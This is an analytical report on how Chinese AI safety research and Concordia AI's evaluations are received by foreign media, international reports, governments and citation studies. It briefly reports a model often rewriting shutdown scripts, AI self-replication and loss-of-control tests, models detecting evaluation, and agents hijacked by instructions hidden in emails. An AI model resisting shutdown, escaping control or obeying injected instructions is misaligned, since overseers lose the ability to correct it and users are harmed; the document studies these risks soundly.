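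Some of the attention comes from foreign hosts who give Concordia a platform. In May 2024, the Carnegie Council, an American ethics organisation, interviewed Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng for a podcast with the same title as the survey. Such interviews bring the work to new listeners without testing it.

EconoTimes and the host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast went further and used Concordia's paper counts. Because both relied on Concordia, their similar figures don't independently confirm each other. If Concordia's database had missed a fifth of the relevant papers, both would have repeated the error.

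Concordia's work can also reach readers without its name. In her Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argued that leading Chinese companies were becoming more serious about safety. As part of her evidence, she noted that DeepSeek had paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. The third party was almost certainly Concordia, but she didn't name it or describe the results.

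The laboratories that Concordia visited in October 2026 seem to have valued it mainly for its knowledge of Chinese attitudes. Besides the briefing at OpenAI, the delegation met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. According to Maxwell, who relays a Politico report, Ng said that American researchers especially wanted to know whether China would consider slowing AI development if the United States did too. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Readers can't answer either question from the Risk Index.

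Likes on the newsletter's posts are weak evidence of the same preference, since the counts are tiny and most readers never click the button. By late 2026, an essay on whether China can safely release its best models openly had 35 likes, while the two posts about that year's monitor results had 6 and 4.

None of these examples shows that Concordia's work changed a decision abroad. Its people may have more influence than its publications. Ng, for instance, is a writer of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and can bring Chinese research into it directly.

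### Concordia's money and position

Concordia describes the monitor as an effort to evaluate models independently. Concordia is independent of any single developer, but it does business with some of the companies it writes about. The monitor included DeepSeek's models before the company paid for its 2026 assessment. Tse has also advised some of the world's leading AI companies, according to a profile by the George H. W. Bush Foundation for U.S.-China Relations.

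Concordia's results so far show no sign that it protects its clients. It reported that DeepSeek's model often rewrote shutdown scripts, even though DeepSeek was a paying client. Bias is more likely in less visible choices, such as which company to praise or which failure to put in a headline. For example, a Concordia researcher said they knew of no Chinese precedent for Z.AI's delay of GLM-5.3, three months before Concordia and Z.AI published joint guidance. The researcher may well have been right, but a journalist would do well to ask someone who doesn't work with Z.AI.

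Concordia would find it hard to live on donations instead. EconoTimes explains that a foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, whose bank account must receive the money. Corvino argues that Chinese rules and funding favour established institutions, and that commercial safety organisations depend on paying customers. Selling advice to AI companies is therefore understandable, but it still creates a conflict of interest.

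Concordia also takes part in events that it reports on. In its special edition on the 2025 World AI Conference, it promised a separate account of the safety forum that it had hosted there. The edition did include some criticism, noting that the government's plan for global AI governance had detailed safety proposals but that it was unclear how anyone would carry them out. Still, Concordia needs invitations from Chinese officials and companies, so it has reason to choose its criticisms carefully.

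Much of Concordia's value as a source comes from the same contacts. Ng used to work with Wang Jisi, a prominent scholar of international relations at Peking University. According to Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*, she manages Concordia's work with the United Nations, the AI summits and unofficial dialogues between countries. Few foreign analysts could get the same access, and an outspoken critic of the Chinese government might lose it.

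### What other observers confirm and dispute

Foreign readers can check some of Concordia's reporting against a translation. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* translates part of a safety report that CAICT published in November 2025. This is probably the report whose low ranking of loss of control Concordia's newsletter covered. Jeffrey Ding, who runs ChinAI, let his readers vote on what to translate, so the selection doesn't depend on Concordia's judgement of what is important, although it does depend on the options he gives them.

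Independent accounts mostly confirm that Chinese interest in frontier risks is real and growing. In their Carnegie Endowment (2025) study, Singer and colleagues trace this interest to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. They argue that including leading Chinese figures in the Bletchley summit and in an international statement on extinction risk helped make safety a legitimate policy subject in China. But they describe safety as secondary to economic growth.

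The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological competition with China, offers a sharper challenge. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) accepts that a community in China works on frontier risks, and names the Shanghai framework as part of it. She argues that this community has far less authority than the security agencies, which want to control information and society, and the economic ministries, which want companies to adopt AI quickly.

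Her main evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security, including the danger that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. He wanted stronger Party leadership and better monitoring, and did not propose slowing development. Lee adds that a Chinese developer usually has more reason to fear punishment for politically sensitive content than to fear some future dangerous capability.

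Lee and Concordia agree on many of the facts. Concordia's newsletter reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had raised the risks of losing control of AI and of AI-assisted biological harm, and Lee reports the same. They differ in emphasis. A survey of frontier safety gives a lot of space to the people who work on it, and foreigners can easily mistake that coverage for a sign of how much power they have. Lee's employer has an interest in competition with China, which may lead her to underrate the scientists' influence. But she is right that a policy document can mention a risk without giving anyone the authority to stop a dangerous model.

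Thorbecke thinks the Party's desire for control could help safety, because officials have little reason to allow autonomous systems that threaten their power. This is plausible for AI that escapes human control, but less convincing for a model that helps criminals make weapons while obeying its operators and censoring political speech.

She also cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, only 3.6 percent of which, about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. This is a useful check on Concordia's paper counts, because a country's researchers can publish dozens of safety papers a month while its companies say very little about the safety of their products.

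Foreign organisations also make their own assessments. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a panel of independent reviewers to grade American, Chinese and European developers. *Red Lines* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, examines Chinese AI systems as a threat to US national security, a very different starting point from Concordia's. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2026 World AI Conference, and three of its four contributors saw the event in Shanghai.

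Concordia's claims are hardest to check on the questions that American laboratories asked in October. Lee reports that China's foreign ministry had already dismissed calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and that state media had called the idea a "Cold War playbook". Chinese researchers and executives may privately disagree. Thorbecke quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, as saying that AI systems able to improve themselves will require international cooperation, but Tang didn't say that his company would slow down. Concordia may know from private conversations how many others share his view, but a laboratory in San Francisco would have to trust Concordia or ask Chinese developers directly.

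## What international reports and Western governments take from Chinese safety work

Officials seldom have time to read individual safety papers, so many rely on summaries by international expert groups. Chinese researchers help write some of these summaries, which can bring Chinese work to foreign governments directly rather than through newspapers or Concordia's newsletter.

The best-known summary is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit started the series to get a shared account of the evidence. This edition has more than 1,200 references, numbered in order of first appearance, so readers can tell from a work's number which section introduced it.

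### Chinese contributors to the International AI Safety Report

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia is one of 24 people in the writing group, and the only one from an organisation in mainland China. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, another member, co-wrote the study of China's AI safety association, so at least two of the writers know Chinese policy well. Two of the 24 senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, are professors at Tsinghua. China also has a nominee on the advisory panel.

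The advisers and panel members could comment on drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the text. Bengio and colleagues also thank 18 companies for their comments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. None of the 18 is from mainland China. Chinese developers may have declined an invitation, but they do not seem to have formally checked what the writers said about their models and safety practices.

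### Which Chinese works the references include

Chinese work is easy to find in the reference list, but much of it describes AI models rather than safety research. Five of the first 12 entries are technical reports on models from Zhipu, Tencent, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Several of the Chinese academic works are surveys, which summarise other people's research. One from Fudan appears in the introduction to AI agents. Another, led from the Harbin Institute of Technology, covers models that invent facts, and a third, from Tsinghua, covers backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Citing a survey gives readers useful background but shows little about whether foreign experts accept any particular Chinese finding.

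The most relevant of these surveys is *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), led from Peking University and co-written by members of the team behind BeaverTails and Safe RLHF. Bengio and colleagues cite it in their section on loss of control, among works on how models come to pursue goals that their developers did not intend. But Ng co-wrote both the survey and the report, so the citation is weak evidence that the survey reached readers abroad without a personal connection.

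The section on cyberattacks also cites CipherBank, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory that tests how well models solve cryptography problems, alongside several similar tests. In this case foreign writers did use a Chinese test as evidence of what models can do, although CipherBank isn't part of the laboratory's risk framework or its two rounds of model tests.

The chapters on capabilities and risks don't cite those two rounds or Fudan's studies of self-replication. The section on loss of control cites both the RepliBench paper and the UK AI Security Institute's summary of it. The two Fudan papers had been available for most of a year when the report came out, and the second appeared at about the same time as RepliBench.

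There are decent reasons to prefer RepliBench in a cautious summary, particularly that RepliBench did not claim AI had crossed a red line. Fudan's result would still have added an example of a complete replication, although the task was easy.

The omission of the Shanghai laboratory's July 2025 results is harder to explain. The researchers had compared Chinese and Western models on hacking, biology and persuasion, and the International AI Safety Report has a section on each. The persuasion experiment would have fitted well into the section on manipulation, which cites many similar experiments. The writers may have left it out because it had no comparison group, or they may have missed it, since it takes up only part of a very long report.

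The report cites an evaluation by METR, an American organization, of the risks of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The Shanghai researchers had tested the same model, though mostly for other abilities.

### What Chinese companies have pledged

Chinese documents are more visible in the report's risk management section, where Bengio and colleagues mention two. One is a set of pledges by Chinese companies, which China's AI Industry Alliance released in December 2024 and updated in 2025.

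The companies promised to test their models with red teams, protect their data and computing infrastructure, and set up teams to manage risk. They also promised to be open about what their models can and can't do, and to research frontier safety. These practices are sensible, but the Chinese pledge is less demanding than the Seoul commitments, because a company could honour it without saying what would make it withhold a model.

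The report covers the pledges in one sentence, next to one on the Seoul commitments, and gives the number of companies as 17, which leaves out those that signed later. It cites the pledges to show that voluntary commitments exist in China, but does not discuss whether the companies kept them. Elsewhere in the section, it cites a study that found companies fulfil voluntary commitments unevenly, and it describes the lack of evidence on compliance as a gap. Both points apply to the Chinese pledges as much as to Western ones.

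Company frameworks get far more space. A long table sets out the covered risks, thresholds and safeguards in 12 of them. It covers only companies that signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework, and it includes no mainland Chinese developers. METR's similar list doesn't include any either. The table couldn't include Chinese frameworks that didn't exist, but a similar summary of what the pledges require would have added only a few lines and given foreign officials information they probably didn't have.

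### TC260's framework and foreign rules

The second document is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, China's main standards committee for AI. In the first version, released in September 2024, the committee already warned that AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. That was three months before the first Fudan paper on self-replication, so the paper can't have prompted the warning.

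In version 2.0, from September 2025, the committee made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It also warned that models could give extremists knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. An organisation judges how serious a risk is by considering where people use the AI system, how capable it is and how widely they use it.

Under the Shanghai framework, by contrast, a developer tests a model against yellow and red lines for particular dangers. TC260's approach covers far more types of AI, including systems with no frontier capabilities, but gives a developer less help in deciding whether a specific model is too dangerous to release.

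Bengio and colleagues describe version 2.0 as guidance on categorising risks and responding to them throughout development and use. They group it with a guide from Southeast Asian governments and list it among the main changes since their previous report. They miss an opportunity by not discussing what TC260 says about weapons or loss of control. Foreign officials often want to know whether Chinese authorities take these risks seriously, and version 2.0 is direct evidence that at least one official committee does. TC260 has since replaced the version they cite.

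The classification could also easily mislead someone who reads only the passage on laws with transparency requirements into concluding that Chinese companies face no binding rules on AI. The passage discusses the European Union, South Korea and California, while China comes up only under voluntary guidance. But China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023 and has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. These rules may have been left out because they deal mostly with content and not with severe risks.

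These citations provide no evidence that a Chinese document changed a foreign rule. The report makes no policy recommendations, and the foreign laws and codes it describes are older than the report itself. An official who drafts a rule later could learn about TC260's framework from the report. Evidence that the framework influenced the rule would have to come from something recognisably Chinese in the text, such as TC260's way of grading risks, or from the official naming the framework as a source.

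Shared vocabulary isn't enough to show that the report drew on Chinese work. For example, the report includes red lines in a table of ways to reduce risk and notes that they are difficult to agree on and enforce, but the phrase is too common to trace to the Shanghai framework.

### A larger Chinese role in Singapore

Chinese institutions had far more say in a second international document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It reports the results of a two-day meeting that Singapore hosted in May 2026, where researchers, companies and officials met to agree on what safety research the world needs most. The report came out in July and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

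| Role | International AI Safety Report 2026 | 2026 Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Senior advisers or steering committee | 2 of 24 from mainland Chinese institutions | 5 of 14 |
| Lead writers | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Mainland companies | None among the 18 company reviewers | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI |
| State bodies | A Chinese nominee on the advisory panel | Two contributors from CAICT |

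The five committee members are Brian Tse of Concordia, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Andrew Yao (here representing the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute), and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Four more of the laboratory's staff contributed, as did Pan Xudong, one of the Fudan researchers who studied self-replication, and a researcher from Palisade, the American group that built on the Fudan work.

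The Western contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, one person from the UK AI Security Institute and one from the European AI Office. South Korea's and Japan's safety institutes also took part. No US government body is listed, so American officials seem to have had no direct part in the year's closest collaboration between Chinese and Western safety researchers.

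All the contributors took part as individuals, so the involvement of CAICT and the European official doesn't commit the Chinese government or the EU to anything.

### Whether the Singapore priorities came from China

Many of the priorities in the Singapore Consensus match problems that Chinese researchers had run into. The contributors want biology studies that measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, which the Shanghai tests did not measure. They also want evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, a problem that Pan's group has studied. For AI agents, they want tests of several agents working together, as in the Shanghai fraud experiment.

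But Western researchers were working on all three problems too. OpenAI had measured how much its models helped people create biological threats, and several British and American groups had studied models that recognise when they are being tested. People from both sides took part, and the finished text doesn't show who proposed what.

Advice on open-weight models is a better test because there is a Chinese document to compare. The Singapore Consensus recommends that, before releasing a model, developers retrain a copy of it for harmful purposes to see the worst an attacker could do. It also recommends removing dangerous material from the training data and preparing society for misuse that developers can't prevent. Concordia and Z.AI give very similar advice in their guidance on open-weight models.

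That guidance came out in November, four months after the Singapore report, so if one influenced the other, the Singapore report probably influenced the Chinese guidance. The simplest explanation is that some of the same people worked on both. Oskar Galeev of Concordia was a lead writer of the Singapore report and a leading author of the guidance. Stephen Casper, another lead writer of the Singapore report, commented on a draft of the guidance. He had also co-written a study, cited in the International AI Safety Report, on how filtering training data makes open-weight models harder to tamper with.

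The Singapore contributors made clearer use of Chinese material in a companion report on AI agents. The report sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring people can interrupt it. For each principle, it describes the policy background in several places, including China, the United States, Singapore and the European Union. A company that runs agents in several countries could use the report to compare what different governments expect. The report presents Chinese governance as one normal approach among several, whereas many American policy papers discuss it mainly as a threat.

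This goes further than a passing citation, but Chinese contributors helped write the Singapore report and Concordia supplied two people to its secretariat, so the report was likely to cover Chinese policy. A Western company adopting one of the Chinese practices after reading about it in the report would be stronger evidence of foreign interest.

The contributors stress that their report is a research agenda, not a policy document, although they include a note to help officials use it for research funding and standards. If a British or European funder cited the Singapore report as a reason to pay for work on one of these priorities, Chinese researchers would have had a small influence on a foreign decision, though nobody could measure it.

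Xue and Zhang helped write the first edition, published in 2025. The International AI Safety Report cites it several times, including on safeguards and on how different organisations can contribute to managing risk. Chinese scientists thus reach the report's readers partly through joint work led from outside China.

### American tests of Chinese models

The US government has concentrated on Chinese models rather than Chinese safety research. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called on the government to evaluate the national security risks of advanced Chinese models. The Department of Commerce does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the UK AI Security Institute. According to CNAS, the department had published only three assessments by June 2026, each weeks or months after the model's release.

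The best known is CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. This figure comes from a test of hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. It measures how easily an outsider can take over the agent, not whether the model will help a user who openly asks for something harmful.

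The Shanghai laboratory had published results on that second question two months before CAISI's evaluation. DeepSeek-V3 had refused few of the harmful biology requests in one of the laboratory's test sets. CAISI could have cited this in its case against DeepSeek, and the finding would have been especially persuasive coming from a government-backed Chinese laboratory.

In its report on the dangers of Chinese AI, CNAS makes much the same choice as the government. The notes to the report's summary and introduction cite CAISI's evaluation, a technical report on Moonshot's Kimi model and a draft of China's five-year plan. CNAS therefore uses Chinese documents as evidence about Chinese technology and policy, but cites no Chinese safety tests in those notes.

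CNAS argues that the West has studied American systems closely but given Chinese developers "a free pass", leaving an "analytical vacuum". Western research may have this gap, but more analysis existed than CNAS suggests. By the time it wrote, the Shanghai laboratory had tested 16 Chinese models in two rounds, and Concordia had been scoring others for months.

CNAS also wants analysts to judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than how far they trail American ones. It argues that a lead makes Americans complacent even when a Chinese model is already dangerous. This is a good argument, and it happens to fit the Shanghai framework, whose yellow lines mark a level of danger regardless of what rival models can do. An American analyst might reject the thresholds but could still use the scores.

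How much the scores would help depends on the question. CNAS divides the risks into three areas:

- **Military and physical harm.** This includes cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both Chinese groups test for these risks, and their results would be directly useful.
- **Influence over people.** CNAS includes censorship, surveillance, propaganda and espionage here. The Shanghai persuasion experiment is relevant to propaganda, but it might weaken the case for alarm, because Claude was more persuasive than the Chinese models.
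- **Economic dependence.** The concern is that foreign companies will come to rely on cheap Chinese models. Safety tests have almost nothing to say about this.

Even in the first area, an American agency would need newer results. The models in the July 2025 tests were about a year old when CNAS published its report, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had released stronger ones. Tests of censorship and espionage would have to come from outside China, since Chinese laboratories are unlikely to publish studies of how their government could exploit Chinese models.

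CNAS makes six recommendations that would increase American testing. It wants the Department of Commerce to publish an assessment of a Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, and to publish a report on China's AI industry twice a year. It also wants a secret programme of adversarial tests at the Department of Energy, public warnings about security flaws, and testing standards for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers.

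The 72-hour target would be hard to meet. A quick assessment can cover standard benchmarks, but testers may need weeks to find out what an agent can do with good tools, and a rushed test could make a dangerous model look harmless. Chinese testers are not much faster, since seven months passed between the two Shanghai reports. But they could give American testers a head start by showing which abilities and weaknesses to look at first.

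### Britain and the European Union

British officials have had more contact with Chinese safety researchers. Nine people from the UK AI Security Institute worked in the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, which mentions the Chinese pledges and TC260's framework. Their role in the report falls well short of the institute using Chinese test results in its own work.

In the European Union, Chinese developers matter more as companies that may have to follow AI rules than as a source of ideas for those rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies comply with the AI Act. By December 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other large Chinese developers had not. Signing is voluntary, but a Chinese company that offers its models in Europe must still comply with the Act and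 find another way to show that it does.

If such a company did so with a Chinese test report, European officials would have to decide whether to accept it, which would probably lead to closer study of Chinese testing methods than citations would. Concordia's place at the European AI Office's workshop on outside evaluators suggests that officials are at least willing to listen to a Chinese tester.

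### Proposals for sharing results

Governments could save effort and learn more by exchanging test results, but proposals differ on who should take part. CNAS wants the US State Department to meet every month with a core group of allies, without China, to share information about China's AI industry.

The Singapore Consensus calls for cooperation that includes rivals, arguing that research on managing risks is often in everyone's interest as long as it avoids valuable commercial secrets. It urges the leaders of the main AI powers, who are due to meet in 2026, to agree to share information and work together on research. Zhou Bowen, who sat on the steering committee, had already gone further by suggesting that countries might recognise one another's evaluation results.

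Full recognition would be a big step, because a government would be relying on a foreign tester's competence and honesty. Countries could more easily start by sharing their methods, as already happens when Chinese researchers use British software or American benchmarks. They could also exchange reports of serious incidents, which the Singapore contributors recommend for cyberattacks.

Governments could share test results for open-weight models without trusting each other much, because an agency can download the same model and repeat the test. It can't do that with an unreleased model, or with one that a company offers only through its own servers and may change at any time. For these, the agency would need the developer's cooperation or would have to trust the foreign tester.

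## What citation studies show, and why Chinese work is read or passed over

Citation studies count thousands or millions of references, so they give a broad picture of whether foreign researchers pass over Chinese work. A few omissions by governments and expert groups are too small a sample to show a general pattern. The most useful studies cover machine learning papers, AI research as a whole and chemistry. None of them measures citations of AI safety work, so they are only indirect evidence about that field.

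A citation count means little without an estimate of what it would be if nationality made no difference. Suppose Chinese researchers write 20 percent of the papers in a field but receive only 10 percent of the references in American papers. That is half the share expected from their output. Prejudice could explain the gap, but so could the Chinese papers being newer, on different subjects or worse. The studies differ mainly in how they calculate the expected share.

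### Machine learning papers at one conference

Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022) used the simplest method in *One Venue, Two Conferences*. They compared each country's share of the papers at NeurIPS, the conference where BeaverTails later appeared, with its share of the references from 2012 to 2021.

| | American papers | Chinese papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of the sample | 60% | 34% |
| Share of references in American papers | 41% | 9% |
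| Share of references in Chinese papers | 34% | 21% |

American and Chinese papers cited each other less than their shares of the sample would suggest, and the shortfall was much larger in the American papers. American papers cited European work more often than Chinese work, although the sample had six times as many Chinese papers as European ones.

The 34 percent is a poor benchmark, because Chinese institutions produced only 13.6 percent of all NeurIPS papers in 2020 and 17.5 percent in 2021. Their share of the sample is probably higher because the researchers took affiliations from AMiner, a Chinese database that had no author information for 43 percent of the papers. Against a benchmark of 17.5 percent, American papers would still cite Chinese work only about half as much as expected, rather than a quarter. Many of the references are also to older papers, from years when China published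 less.

Comparing the rows of the table does not require the sample shares. American papers cite Chinese work less than half as often as Chinese papers do (9 against 21 percent), while Chinese papers cite American work almost as often as American papers do (34 against 41 percent). Some preference for work from one's own country is normal, but it is much weaker in Chinese papers, which cite American work more than Chinese work.

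Zhao and colleagues kept 1,792 of the 9,460 papers. They removed papers from the laboratories of multinational companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, because the data seldom shows which office an author works in. They also removed papers with authors from more than one region. The study therefore leaves out many of the most important AI companies, along with the joint papers on which American and Chinese researchers work together most closely.

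A far larger study, *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding about American papers. It covered 39 million papers from all fields of science, published between 2000 and 2022. The researchers found that Americans showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese work, while Chinese researchers had a far greater tendency to cite American work. Other countries became more willing to cite Chinese work over the period, but still cited it less than the study's model predicted.

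### AI research as a whole

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, used a more careful benchmark. They collected nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, plus other papers that cited them. For each year, they generated 500 random versions of the world's citation network. These versions preserved, on average, each country's total citations and number of partner countries, but otherwise left to chance which countries cited each other.

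The average over the random versions is the expected number of citations between two countries. Gallo and colleagues compared it with the real number by calculating a z-score:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the random versions vary. Suppose two countries exchange 600 citations in a year when the random versions average 1,000, with a standard deviation of 200. The score is −2. Ten years later they exchange 1,200 citations, but the average has risen to 3,000 and the standard deviation to 600, so the score is −3. The countries cite each other twice as often as before, but less relative to how much research they produce.

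Gallo and colleagues found that no other pair of countries has exchanged more AI citations or co-authored more AI papers since 2008 than the United States and China. Both numbers kept rising, but more slowly than the random model predicted, and the shortfall grew between 2000 and 2021.

Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China, while France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved towards China and away from the United States. Groups in Singapore and South Korea have also used or built on Peking University's safety work, though a couple of examples prove little. Still, the differences between countries show that American habits are a poor guide to the rest of the world.

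The study adds together citations in both directions, so it can't show whether Americans were passing over Chinese papers or the other way round. Politics may not be the main cause of the drift, because most of the largest producers of AI research, including the big European countries, were moving apart from one another. The study covers AI papers only up to 2021, two years before Peking University released BeaverTails.

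### Chemistry papers of similar quality

Neither benchmark accounts for the possibility that Chinese papers are worse. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) made the most thorough attempt to do so in *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, using papers by elite chemists outside the United States.

Qiu and colleagues matched 6,905 papers from China with 9,287 from other countries. The matched papers appeared in the same journal in the same year and had similar numbers of authors, and their lead scientists had finished their doctorates at about the same time. The papers also had similar numbers of citations from outside the United States, which the researchers used as a measure of quality. They gave less weight to citations from a paper's own country where such citations were unusually common, as they are in China.

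Next, they used software to find later American papers on closely related subjects. This gave 188,753 pairs in which the American paper could reasonably have cited the other, but it did so in only 3.2 percent of them. The citation rate for Chinese papers was about 0.9 percentage points, or 28 percent, lower than for the matched papers from elsewhere.

A comparison of all chemistry papers, without any matching, gives a discount of 48 percent. Accounting for year and journal reduces it to 24 percent, so these two factors explain about half of the raw gap. The remaining discount showed no clear trend over nearly two decades of papers, and no other leading chemistry country in the study had a similar one.

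The 28 percent figure relies on citations from outside the United States, which are an imperfect measure of quality. The related papers that the software found also include only 14 percent of the American papers that actually cited the matched ones. Qiu and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with different kinds of teams and citation habits, and AI safety is such a field. Safety researchers often publish outside journals and cite blog posts and company reports, which have no equivalent in chemistry.

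### What exists on AI safety

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done the same for AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses a similar method, mapping co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, but it compares safety researchers with AI ethics researchers rather than comparing countries.

The best available figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. According to ETO's *AI safety*, authors at Chinese institutions contributed to 12 percent of the English-language safety articles published from 2019 to 2024, and to 16 percent of the most cited ones. The American shares were 21 and 30 percent.

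| | United States | China |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety articles | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Average citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Articles among the most cited | 1,643 | 916 |
| Most cited as a share of the country's articles | 13.9% | 13.5% |

A Chinese safety article is almost as likely as an American one to be in the most cited tenth, which ETO selects separately for each year. Average citation counts make Chinese work look clearly less influential, which is misleading because China's output more than quadrupled over the period, so its articles are newer and have had less time to collect citations. Selecting by year corrects for this. Tsinghua had 145 articles in the top tenth, more than any other institution, with Carnegie Mellon second at 126.

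The figures don't show who cites the papers. For AI in general, *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that at most half of the citations to Chinese work came from foreign papers, compared with more than half for American work. A Chinese safety article could reach the top tenth mainly because other Chinese researchers cite it.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* also says that it uses a "very broad definition" of safety and that the machine learning model that picks out the articles is sometimes wrong. Much of the total is probably about the reliability or security of ordinary AI systems. A proper study would start with a narrower list, such as Concordia AI's database of frontier safety papers, find Western papers on the same subjects from the same months, and count citations to each from institutions outside both countries.

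### Language

Language does not explain the gap well for research papers. Qiu and colleagues looked only at articles in English-language journals and still found that Chinese work was cited less. Chemists in English-speaking countries had no advantage over others, and accounting for language and distance barely changed the result. The main Chinese safety datasets and model tests are also in English.

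Spoken English may matter more. Zhao and colleagues recall that a prominent professor advised students on Twitter to skip conference talks by Chinese authors, saying they would be hard to follow or of poor quality. Students who took this advice would miss new work before it was widely cited.

Many official documents and news reports are available only in Chinese. Machine translation helps foreign readers only once they know that a document exists.

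### Networks and forums

People cite work they have heard of, and they often hear of it from people they know. In the chemistry study, the discount was less than half as large for Chinese scientists who had trained in the United States, although this result is statistically weak. There was no clear discount when the American paper had an author with a Chinese name. Qiu and colleagues think limited access to American networks best explains their evidence.

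Hostility to Chinese people explains the citation gap less well, because forty chemists with Chinese names who worked outside mainland China were not under-cited. Qiu and colleagues can't rule out hostility to Chinese institutions, because their sample included no foreign scientists working at those institutions.

The evidence on networks is mixed. Qiu and colleagues mention a study of early COVID-19 papers, which found that Chinese papers got less attention than American ones but didn't find that networks explained the difference. Wu and colleagues followed 8,179 scientists who had moved abroad. The move greatly changed whom they worked with but had little effect on citations.

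Chinese and American researchers also write AI safety papers together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) shows that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American safety papers, and stayed first. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors, so these collaborations involve only a minority of researchers.

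Much of Western safety research developed outside universities, in small non-profits funded by a few wealthy donors. Its members argue on websites such as the discussion forum LessWrong, where a researcher can become well known before publishing a conference paper. Chinese safety researchers are mostly professors with conventional academic careers, according to the host of the podcast Cognitive Revolution. He asked one who had written many safety papers whether colleagues compared their "p(doom)", their personal estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, over lunch. The professor was surprised that Americans did this, and said he and his colleagues didn't really read *AI 2027*, a popular American scenario about a race to superintelligence, because it was too political.

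This is a plausible reason why Western researchers overlook Chinese authors, since they are less likely to come across a paper that nobody discusses on the forums. But the evidence is mostly anecdotal, and the host didn't name the people he met, so nobody can check how typical they were. Chinese researchers may also follow international debates without taking part in them. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay, describes many of the younger ones as well aware of the debates on X and other international platforms.

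Personal contacts probably matter less for finding a dataset than for finding an argument. A company that needs thousands of labelled answers can find BeaverTails by searching a website, without knowing the people who made it. But readers usually need someone to recommend a paper before they learn that a Shanghai laboratory has a useful view on thresholds for biological risk.

### Different topics

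Researchers in the two countries sometimes work on different problems. Zhao and colleagues give the example of software that tracks several people through a video, a popular research subject in China. Many North American researchers avoid it because of concerns about surveillance. Duke University withdrew a tracking dataset because the students in the videos hadn't consented, but Chinese researchers kept using it.

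Topic differences can't fully explain the citation discount, even in machine learning. When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Deep Forests, a general method from Nanjing University, had more than 600 citations, mostly from China, although it had nothing to do with surveillance. In chemistry, the discount remained after controlling for the subfields in which each country specialises.

For AI safety, the explanation is weaker still, because much Chinese work addresses the same problems as Western work. The host of The Cognitive Revolution went through a series of Chinese papers on self-replication, deception and models that recognise when they are being tested, and thought he could match nearly every one with a Western counterpart. He did notice more Chinese interest in robots, reliability and child protection.

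Chinese papers may be cited less when their findings resemble those of better-known groups. A British researcher who needs a reference on models that recognise when they are being tested probably already knows one from Anthropic or Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception in AI. A Chinese paper with a similar finding would add little to the argument, so the researcher has no particular reason to look for it. This would disadvantage any lesser-known group, wherever it is based.

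### Whether some neglect is deserved

Researchers can't read every paper, and Chinese groups alone publish dozens on frontier safety a month. If many of these repeat Western results or make weak arguments, researchers are right to skip most of them and cite the work that first presented the idea or tested it best.

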